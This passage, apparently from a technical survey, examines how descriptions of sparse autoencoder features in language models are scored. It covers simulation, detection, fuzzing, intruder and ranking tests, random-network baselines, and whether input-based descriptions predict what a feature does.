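The judge usually predicts on a scale with about ten steps up to the feature's maximum, so outliers can cause problems, as Zhang and Wang point out. If a feature reached 100 once but otherwise fires between 1 and 9, all its ordinary firings fall into the lowest step. Simulation can also score broad descriptions too highly. EleutherAI notes that a judge could predict that the feature fires on every "stop" and still get a high correlation if the test passages contain few cases where "stop" appears and the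 feature doesn't fire.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue for simpler yes-or-no questions. An SAE feature is zero on nearly every token, so knowing when it fires captures most of its variance. Simpler questions are also cheaper. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features, using Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 100 passages per feature, would cost about \$600 to \$700 with either of the two tests below. Simulation would cost \$3,600 with a shortcut that many commercial models don't allow, and \$18,700 without it.

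In detection, the judge reads the description and five passages in random order, and answers 1 or 0 for each. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each decile of its activations, and 100 non-activating ones. Guessing would be right half the time. Random descriptions had a median score of 0.51, and a quarter of them scored 0.58 or more, so a single score of 0.58 is weak evidence for a description.

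An unbalanced sample can inflate a judge's accuracy. EleutherAI originally used 50 activating passages and 20 silent ones, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. It therefore reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two groups and gives such a judge 50%.

Detection doesn't test whether the description identifies the right token. If a feature fires on the comma after each ingredient in a recipe, the description "recipes" could get a perfect score.

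Fuzzing adds this check. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks fit the description. In EleutherAI's version, all 70 passages activate the feature, but 20 have randomly chosen inactive tokens marked instead of the active ones. The chance level for balanced accuracy is again 50%. The description "the word *stop*" would do very well on this test, because the judge never sees a marked "stop" where the feature is inactive. In EleutherAI's experiments, the judge also failed badly on the wrongly marked passages, which is worrying because random marks should be easy to reject.

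| Test | What the judge sees | What the judge answers | Chance level | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A description and a passage | An activation for every token | Correlation of 0 | Descriptions that are too broad |
| Detection | A description and unmarked passages | Yes or no for each passage | 50% if balanced | Which token activates the feature |
| Fuzzing | A description and passages with marked tokens | Yes or no for each passage | 50% if balanced | Context that the feature needs |
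| Intruder detection | Five passages with marked tokens and no description | Which passage doesn't belong | 20% | Whether the feature has one pattern or several |

Differences between these scores can show what is wrong with a description. For example, Paulo and colleagues report that a feature in Gemma 2 9B described as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge recognised a marked "is" as correct, but so many sentences contain a linking verb that it couldn't use the description to tell which passages activate the feature. Another feature, for web links that contain search terms or similar data, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The judge could tell that the marks were on a link, but it couldn't predict which parts of the link would activate the feature.

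Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores and 0.73 with detection scores. The correlation between detection and simulation was lower, at 0.44, probably because only simulation depends on finding the exact token.

### Finding the intruder

A test that uses no description of the feature avoids the problem of a bad explainer. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show the judge five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature and have the active tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one, and has a similar number of tokens marked at random. The judge has to find the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

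A high score shows that the activating passages have something recognisable in common. It doesn't show what that is, or whether it is just one thing. Consider again the feature from Zhang and Wang that fires only on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, and suppose that half its firings are on each. If all four activating passages show the same pattern (a probability of 1/8) or split two and two (3/8), the intruder is the only passage without a partner. If they split three and one (1/2), two passages look out of place and the judge has to guess between them. The expected accuracy is

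$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{3}{8} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

The score could be even higher if the two patterns activate the feature with different strengths. Paulo and Belrose take all four activating passages from the same decile. If Socrates always activates the feature more strongly than Los Angeles, the four passages will always show the same pattern, and a perfect judge will score 100% on a polysemantic feature.

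They also tried a variant that could catch this, in which all five passages activate the feature but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If strong and weak firings look alike, accuracy should be about 20%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when four passages came from the top decile and the intruder came from the bottom one, so many features respond to visibly different text at different strengths. With four weak passages and one strong intruder, accuracy was only 13%, which is below chance, possibly because weak passages vary so much that the clear, strong one doesn't look like the odd one out.

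### Human and model judges

Paulo and Belrose took the intruder test themselves on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They averaged 64% overall and 78% on passages from the highest deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the features in a similar order (rank correlation 0.83) but were somewhat lower. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored only 27%, so a weak judge can make a good dictionary look uninterpretable.

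The human scores are rough because most features were tested with only 10 to 20 questions. If a feature's true accuracy is 64%, a score based on 15 questions has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. In a smaller comparison of 40 features, the two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's.

Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, on a four-point scale. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Part of fuzzing's lead may come from its similarity to the rating task, since the top rating required the description to account for the active tokens. But fuzzing also agreed better than detection (0.77 against 0.48) with the human scores on the intruder test, which people took without seeing any descriptions.

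Models also seem to describe features about as well as people do. EleutherAI compared descriptions that one researcher wrote for 35 features with descriptions that models wrote for 350, and found them similar. It cautions that descriptions written by people don't always score well on fuzzing and detection, even when other people find them good.

### How the sample decides the score

Even a perfect judge can give a wrong description a perfect score if the sample is badly chosen. Suppose the Socrates and Los Angeles feature fires at about 10 on every mention of Socrates and at about 6 on every mention of Los Angeles. Its strongest examples all mention Socrates, so the explainer writes "mentions of Socrates". The table compares this description with three others on a detection test of 200 passages, assuming that one in ten random passages where the feature doesn't fire names a famous person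 or place.

| Passages in the test | "Socrates" | "Napoleon" | "Famous people and places" | "Socrates or Los Angeles" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random, none activating | 100% | about 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 100 strongest, 100 random silent | 100% | about 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 100 from all firings, 100 random silent | 75% | about 50% | 95% | 100% |
| 100 from all firings, 100 silent that name other famous people or places | 75% | about 50% | 50% | 100% |

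The first row shows the problem with rare features described earlier. If the feature never fires in the sample, even "Napoleon" looks as good as the right answer. For this feature, the chance of that happening in 200 random passages of 32 tokens is about 53%.

Using the strongest examples as positives reveals the error in the description "Napoleon" but not the one in "Socrates". Testing top examples against random text can only show whether a description separates strong firing from silence, and "Socrates" does that perfectly. Sampling positives from all the firings reveals the half that "Socrates" misses. The vague description still scores 95%, and falls to chance only when the silent passages also name famous people and places.

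Another way to catch "Napoleon" is to change the formula. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, test each description on four active and four inactive passages. If the judge accepts a share $r^+$ of the active passages and rejects a share $r^-$ of the inactive ones, the score is

$$\frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

or zero if both shares are zero. "Napoleon" now scores 0 instead of about 50%, as does a description so vague that the judge accepts everything. "Socrates" scores 0.67 if two of the four active passages are about Los Angeles. The chance level also changes, and is about 0.43 for a judge who flips a coin for each passage. This formula can't fix a poor choice of passages. If all four active ones are about Socrates, the incomplete description still gets full marks.

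Sampling also affects what the explainer writes. Paulo and colleagues found that examples from the whole activation range gave better descriptions on average than top examples alone, though not for every feature. A test that used only top examples would not have shown this advantage. For a feature that fires on "buffer" and related words, the explainer used the top examples to describe buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 0.74 on detection. With examples from the whole range, it also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", and the score rose to 0.93. For a feature about food and leftovers, the top examples led to a clear description, which scored 0.89, while the wider sample led to a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

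Random silent passages are usually too easy to reject. A random passage is unlikely to contain "stop", so it can't show whether the feature needs "don't" or "won't" before it. One remedy is to choose silent passages that activate a feature with a similar decoder direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for eight models. They used the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the judge's confidence separated activating passages from silent ones. For randomly chosen features, the harder passages lowered the average AUC in all eight models, including from 0.75 to 0.68 in GPT-2 and from 0.83 to 0.68 in Gemma-2-9B. Some of the drop may come from the features themselves, because a feature can fail to activate on a passage that fits its description perfectly.

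### Ranking three examples by strength

Yes-or-no tests ignore how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang propose a ranking test as part of a method called DAME, or Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. For each feature, it works as follows:

1. Collect short sequences that activate the feature and sort them by peak activation.
2. Give the explainer the top 20, without their activation values, and ask for a description of at most 15 words.
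3. From the remaining sequences, form a high, a middle and a low group.
4. Show the judge one example from each group and ask it to rank the three by strength, using only the description.
5. Repeat this for 20 questions and record the share in which the whole order is right.

Three examples can be ordered in six ways, so guessing succeeds 17% of the time. Every question covers a wide range of activation strengths, so a rare feature can't pass just because it never fires in the sample.

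To check the ranking test, Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial features with known rules for when they fire strongly, moderately and not at all. They wrote two descriptions of each feature, one correct and one with the strong and moderate cases swapped. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A test based on predicting activation levels did so for 67, and the yes-or-no tests for at most 22. The yes-or-no tests could do little to separate the two descriptions, because both imply the same answers about where the feature fires. This is good evidence that ranking can detect a wrong claim about strength. But ordinary 15-word descriptions may not mention strength, especially when the explainer wasn't given activation values.

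Ranking can even give an incomplete description a higher score than a correct one. With the strengths assumed earlier, and enough text to fill the groups, the high and middle examples are both about Socrates and the low one is about Los Angeles. A judge given the description "Socrates" will put Los Angeles last and guess the order of the other two, which is right 50% of the time. With "Socrates or Los Angeles", all three examples fit equally well, so the judge must guess the whole order and is right only 17% of the time. The correct description scores as well only if it adds that Socrates activates the feature more strongly. An exactly right description of a bracket feature would also score badly if the feature fired at nearly the same strength on every bracket.

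### Do the features that matter most score worse?

DAME also changes which features researchers test. A feature's dominance is its share of the total activation on a token,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}$$

averaged over all tokens. If three features are active on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Dominance is usually concentrated in a few features. In the median dictionary that Zhang and Wang studied, the ten most frequently firing features supplied 7.8% of the activation on a token, out of thousands of features. An average over a random sample of features gives these ten almost no weight.

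They sorted each dictionary's features by dominance, divided them into quarters and sampled from each. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the judge ranked all three examples correctly in 61.8% of questions for the most dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The difference of 2.3 percentage points is statistically significant but small, amounting to less than half a question at 20 questions per feature. In about a third of the dictionaries, the most dominant quarter did not score lower than the rest.

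The gap varies with the type of autoencoder. It is 5.1 points for TopK and 5.9 for BatchTopK, which sets one limit on active features for a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token, but only 1.1 for plain ReLU. For JumpReLU and for Gated autoencoders, which decide separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, the dominant features scored slightly higher, but not significantly. Zhang and Wang suggest that these autoencoders had too many active features for the gap to appear. On artificial data where they controlled sparsity directly, JumpReLU had the largest gap.

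Larger models gave mixed results. Dominant features scored lower in 75% of the dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. If dominance made no difference, dominant features would score lower in about half the dictionaries by chance.

Several checks make it less likely that the gap is a simple artefact. It remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that fire about equally often, and when they allowed descriptions of up to 60 words. They also tried every combination of Mistral-7B and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as explainer and judge on six dictionaries. The dominant features scored lower in 23 of the 24 comparisons, but the average gap ranged from 3.3 to 18.8 points depending on the combination, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

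Zhang and Wang interpret the gap as a sign that dominant features are less monosemantic. It may instead be harder to predict from a short description how strongly these features activate. In two dictionaries chosen because they had a gap, dominant features scored 11.8 and 9.5 points lower than the others on the ranking test, but there was almost no difference on a yes-or-no test of the same features. So in these two dictionaries, descriptions of dominant features predicted whether a feature fires about as well as descriptions of other features did, but were worse at predicting how strongly.

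### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan found a larger gap, using a different definition of importance. They set one feature at a time to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text. They then compared the 100 features that had the largest effect with 100 random ones.

Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. As a result, a single direction can account for most of the variance in a layer, between 70% and 99.9% in the middle layers studied. An SAE can reconstruct this direction with one well-aligned feature or with dozens of partly aligned features whose other components cancel out. The TopK training objective doesn't favour either solution. Removing one of the partly aligned features disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions,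 so the feature looks important even if it has no clear pattern of its own.

As a correction, Delisle and Tan removed this direction from the activations before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The table shows the average AUC on the detection test with random silent passages. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the descriptions and Mistral Small 24B judged them.

| Model | 100 random features | 100 most important | 100 most important after the correction |
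|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.470 | 0.727 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.551 | 0.732 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.521 | 0.722 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.742 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.760 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.761 | 0.768 |

In GPT-2, descriptions of the most important features scored no better than guessing, while descriptions of random features scored respectably on average. Descriptions of the most important features also scored near chance in Qwen-2.5-7B and all three Pythia models tested. The correction changes which features rank as most important, and descriptions of the new top-ranked features scored almost as well as those of random features.

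In Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma models, by contrast, the important features already had good scores. The correction lowered the score in Llama and Gemma-2-2B and barely changed it in Gemma-2-9B. Massive activations are therefore not a general explanation for poor descriptions.

The choice of explainer and judge also strongly affects the scores. When Mistral wrote the descriptions and Qwen judged them, the important features in GPT-2 scored 0.665 instead of 0.470, and the gap between them and random features shrank from 0.28 to 0.05. The correction still raised the score in all five affected models, by 0.05 to 0.11. So the problem isn't limited to one explainer and judge, although the near-chance score in GPT-2 depends on which pair is used.

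## Would a random network pass the same tests?

A judge can predict where a feature fires better than by guessing even if the language model is untrained. Text has regularities of its own, and a transformer starts by giving every occurrence of a token the same vector, called the token's embedding. An untrained network scrambles these vectors, but it scrambles every "papers" in much the same way, so an SAE can still learn a feature for that word. The feature's strongest examples will all peak on "papers", and a judge will easily predict where it fires. To measure how much of a score depends on training, researchers repeat the tests with random weights in either the language model or the autoencoder.

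### Shuffling a trained model's weights

Bricken and colleagues built a control of this kind from their one-layer model. They shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, which keeps the values but destroys the structure learned in training, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, but the researchers could not find an interpretation that explained them well.

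The shuffled model's features nevertheless had a higher median automated interpretability score than the trained model's. The researchers traced this to single-token features, which they defined as features whose strongest token is the same in all 20 examples from the top activation interval. The shuffled model had more of them, and they were purer, firing on the same token even at their weakest activations. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about as low as polysemantic neurons.

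A median can hide a difference like this. Suppose that every single-token feature scores 0.9. In the shuffled model, these make up 60% of the features and the rest score 0.2. In the trained model, they make up 30% and the rest score 0.6. The median is then 0.9 for the shuffled model and 0.6 for the trained one, even though the trained model's features score at least as high in both groups. The trained model does have the higher mean, 0.69 compared with 0.62.

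The human rating favoured the trained model, but the rubric put the shuffled model at a slight disadvantage. Three of the 14 points depend on the tokens that a feature makes more likely, and a shuffled model's features get none of those points. Even a perfect single-token feature in a shuffled model could therefore score only 11, below the trained model's median of 12.

### Randomised transformers of several sizes

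Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model.

| Version | What is random | Does a token always enter as the same vector? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Yes |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Every weight matrix, replaced by noise with the same mean and variance | Yes |
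| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, except that the trained input and output embeddings stay | Yes |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they stood before training began | Yes |
| Control | The input only: each token gets a new random vector every time it occurs | No |

For each SAE, the researchers scored descriptions of 100 random features by fuzzing. The trained model and its three randomised versions had similar scores, and the control scored much lower. Detection gave similar results. The result also held when they trained the SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied the dictionary size. The scores didn't depend much on dictionary quality either. In Pythia-1B, a tiny dictionary with four active features per token reconstructed the activations much less well but had similar interpretability scores.

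The control has all the trained model's layers and still scores badly, which suggests that the score depends heavily on consistent token vectors. The result doesn't show that the trained layers add nothing, because their input was noise unlike anything they received in training.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the high scores of random models. One is that the input is already a sparse mixture and random layers preserve it. Suppose the input vector is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \text{noise}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a mostly zero list of the properties present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

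$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W(\text{noise})$$

The directions have changed, but the list $\mathbf{z}$ is the same, so an SAE can still be trained to recover it. The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. In a toy experiment, SAEs could represent the output of a random MLP fairly sparsely even when the MLP's input was featureless noise. The researchers don't say which explanation matters more in transformers.

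*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, the version published at ICLR 2026, limits the finding to "many settings". It also says that SAEs may capture things in trained models that random models lack, and that average scores don't reveal them.

### Measuring how abstract a feature is

One randomised feature in Pythia-6.9B fires on the token "trainers", regardless of its meaning. Its three top examples concern trainers at a tennis club, training simulators for medical staff and a brand of sports shoe, and their activations are almost equal (13.1, 13.1 and 13.0). Another randomised feature responds to the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov".

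To measure this difference across many features, Heap and colleagues calculate how widely a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that splits its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as you would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise with depth.

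High entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract, since the control's features had high entropy and no describable pattern. Plotting entropy against the fuzzing score in Pythia-6.9B is more informative. In the randomised models, the more different tokens a feature fired on, the worse its description scored. The trained model had some features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. This difference, which an average score hides, is good evidence that training adds something.

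Entropy is a rough measure, though. One of Bricken and colleagues' features fires on "the" in mathematical text, which requires the model to use context. Its entropy would be close to 0, the same as for a feature that fires on every "the". Heap and colleagues also calculate entropy from the strongest examples alone, so a feature that is narrow when it fires strongly but broad when it fires weakly will look narrow.

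### Randomising the autoencoder instead

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model as it was and fixed parts of the SAE at random. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, each feature keeps the random direction it started with. The encoder can still learn when the feature should fire.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or more. The encoder again learns freely.
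- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine when a feature fires stay random. Training can change only the firing threshold and the decoder.

The paper measured interpretability with a detection test on 200 random features from each SAE, using GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and judge. The explainer described each feature from up to 15 of its strongest examples. The test then used 50 passages that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 that did not activate it. The paper's summary gives scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. In the main text, the closest comparison is between the soft-frozen and fully trained versions of a BatchTopK autoencoder, which scored 0.88 and 0.90.

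A gap of 0.02 is small but may be real. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a similar test five times on one SAE for the same layer of the same model, Gemma-2-2B. The scores varied so little that a difference of 0.016 between two single runs would be statistically significant. This threshold accounts for noise from repeating the test, but not for variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their interpretability comparison only once.

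More importantly, the two decoder baselines are poor tests of what a feature detects, because the encoder determines when a feature fires and both baselines leave it free to learn. Their high scores show that a feature can have a readable firing pattern even if its output direction is largely random. Only the frozen encoder fixes the firing patterns at random, and it did much worse, so training the encoder makes a large difference on this test. About 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7, while the average fully trained feature scored 0.90.

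The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has almost no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, which rules out close alignment but still allows substantial partial alignment.

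They also compared the SAEs on three other measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. Probing accuracy is how well the single best feature identifies a labelled concept, where 0.5 is chance. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. The table gives averages over three training runs of BatchTopK autoencoders.

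| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match fully trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72), but "surprisingly close" would be fairer than "match". The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the baseline editing score from the soft-frozen one, so no single baseline does that well on both. Across two autoencoder designs and three layers in two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three runs each, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

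### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and an average of 20 active at a time, and checked how many of the true directions had a close match among the SAE's learned features.

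In the more realistic version of the data, some directions were far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and TopK recovered 43%. They found the most common directions and missed nearly all the rest.

These percentages count every direction equally, however rare it is. The probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ to $10^{-1.2}$, so the most common share $q$ of the directions accounts for about

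$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all occurrences. If the SAEs recovered exactly the most common directions, 7–9% of them would cover 50–59% of occurrences, and TopK's 43% would cover almost 99%. Much of the gap between 71% of the variance and 7–9% of the features could therefore come from how common the recovered features are. The missed features are still a problem for anyone who is looking for a rare concept.

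In the other version of the test, all 3,200 directions were equally common, so frequency can't explain the results. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found only 3) but still explained about 67% of the variance. This is the paper's clearest evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its input fairly well with the wrong features.

A rough calculation shows how this is possible. The closest of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions will have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with any given vector, so subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes about 12% of its squared length. Repeating this 20 times with the best remaining direction would leave about $0.88^{20} \approx 8\%$ of the squared length. An encoder can't choose that well in a single step, but with so many directions, a dictionary doesn't need the true ones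 to reconstruct most of a vector.

It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike features in real text. TopK also showed no advantage on real activations, where its frozen baselines came about as close to its fully trained version as the other designs' frozen baselines came to theirs.

### What a high score still supports

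The random baselines undermine the claim that a feature is a unit the model learned and uses, because a high score is equally compatible with a regularity in the text that would survive in any network. These results don't show that any particular description is false. "Fires on the token *trainers*" correctly describes the randomised feature and would predict its activations on new text.

Some feature descriptions are easier for a random network to match than others. Any network that gives "]" a consistent vector could produce the closing-bracket feature, with top examples that all contain that character. A feature for the end of an aside would be harder to produce, because it would have to fire on only some brackets and dashes, depending on the words before them. Nothing in random embeddings makes "children" more like "dogs" than like "child", so a feature for plural nouns in general would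 be strong evidence of learning.

Defenders of SAEs made a related argument in response to the study by Heap and colleagues, in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter blames the evaluation method and expects features from random networks to be much worse on inspection. Another points out that single-token features are the easiest to describe and that the paper's sample of randomised features consists of them. The entropy results support both points. The second commenter also says a random transformer would have no features for position in the text. This is less certain, because some models add a fixed vector for each position, and random layers could preserve that vector just as they preserve tokens.

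The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first seems. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. Chanin's audit supports that criticism. He compared four similar SAEs, each trained from three random starting points, and found that only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell them apart. Automated interpretability was not one of the seven.

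Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting point. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of the others or almost none. Descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the stable ones.

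Features with frozen random decoders would fail this test, because each run starts from different directions. Even two soft-frozen features that turned as far as possible towards the same target would typically have a similarity of only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. But the test can't replace a comparison with a randomised language model. A feature for "papers" in a random model could reappear every time, since the word has the same vector in every run. Failing the test also doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different dictionaries occupy much the same region of the activation space, which each dictionary divides up differently.

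### Which comparisons to report

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines with the same data and settings as the SAE under study. Researchers should then apply every measure they use to support their claims to the baselines as well, repeat the training from several starting points where possible, and report the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each measure. The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for claims about what features detect.

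A study that claims its features reflect what the language model learned also needs an SAE trained on a randomised version of that model. It should state whether the embeddings were randomised too, because trained embeddings already contain a lot of information about meaning. It should also report scores for single-token features separately, because a large number of these easy cases could hide a difference, as they did in the shuffled model.

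To test an individual feature, researchers can search the randomised model's dictionary for the feature that best matches the same description, choosing it on one set of text and scoring it on another. If the description is "the token *]*", the best match may have an F1 close to 1, so a high F1 in the trained model is little evidence of learning. For "plural nouns", if the most common plural makes up 2% of all plurals, a feature that detects that one word perfectly has an F1 of only about 0.04. A trained feature with an F1 of 0.8 would then score far higher than any single-token feature could.

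## Does knowing what a feature detects tell us what it does?

A description can be right about the text that activates a feature and wrong about what the feature does, because later layers may not use the feature, or may use it for something unexpected. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested this in 2023, using descriptions that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions affected the model's output about as much as neurons chosen at random.

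The test copies a neuron's activation from one prompt to another. Suppose the model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers record a neuron's activation on the first prompt and insert it while the model processes the second. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, comparing years, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They covered concepts mentioned in about 80,000 of the descriptions.

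The researchers swapped groups of neurons and compared three ways of choosing them: at random, by GPT-4's descriptions and their scores, and by how much more strongly a neuron fired on the relevant words than on other words in the test. Swapping the neurons chosen by the third method had by far the largest effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. The descriptions beat random choice only for numbers, and even then did much worse than the third method.

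The third method also uses only input evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that inputs are uninformative about function. The descriptions were poor. In a separate check of 300 neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8, neurons fired on an average of 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the phrases they fired on fitted the descriptions. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage here.) But the third method had the advantage of seeing the test inputs, and it worked for groups of hundreds of neurons, while the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron reliably changed the answer.

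### How a later layer can ignore a feature

An SAE feature with strength $f$ and decoder direction $\mathbf{d}$ stands for the vector $f\mathbf{d}$ in the model's activations. If we ignore the rescaling between layers, a later neuron with input weights $\mathbf{w}$ receives

$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (f\mathbf{d}) = f\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d})$$

from it. If $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{d}$ is close to zero for everything that reads the vector later, the feature has almost no effect, however selectively it fires. SAE training doesn't rule this out, because it rewards an accurate reconstruction of the activations whether or not the model uses them.

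A feature can also have a large effect that doesn't resemble its inputs. The plural-noun neurons in Pythia-1b fire on words like "keys" and help the model predict "are" rather than "is", so a list of the words they promote would not look like a list of plural nouns.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a related mistake about where a model uses information. Methods that look for the place where a prompt's cue is easiest to recover tend to favour early layers, because the model has transformed the cue least there. Layer 3 scored highest in the paper's experiment, but this was not evidence that the model used the cue there.

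### Describing features by their effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions based on top-activating examples with two kinds based on outputs. The first method multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every possible next token. A language model then describes the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second method amplifies the feature on 32 short passages and describes the tokens whose scores change most.

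Every description went through an input test and an output test. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't, and the description passed if the feature was more active on the first five. For the output test, a judge saw three sets of generated text, one written with this feature amplified and two with other features amplified, and had to pick the set that matched the description, which a random guess would get right a third of the time.

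Descriptions based on top examples did better on the input test, and descriptions based on outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of description usually gave the best results on both tests. In Gemma-2, the combinations scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the best single method.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input and output descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features, using descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of pairs. In 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the "trade war" feature. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. So top examples are often a reasonable guide to what a feature does, but a reader can't tell from them alone which of these cases applies.

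Describing how a feature affects the model's output can also help to find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and tried to activate them with text based on the tokens they promote or suppress. They found an activating text for 62% of the features in the residual stream, but for only 9% of those in MLP layers. They made up to 1,600 attempts per feature, so some of the successes may have been luck.

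### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature an input score and an output score. Let $T$ be the set of tokens on which the feature peaks in its strong examples, and $L$ the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of $T$ that also appears in $L$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

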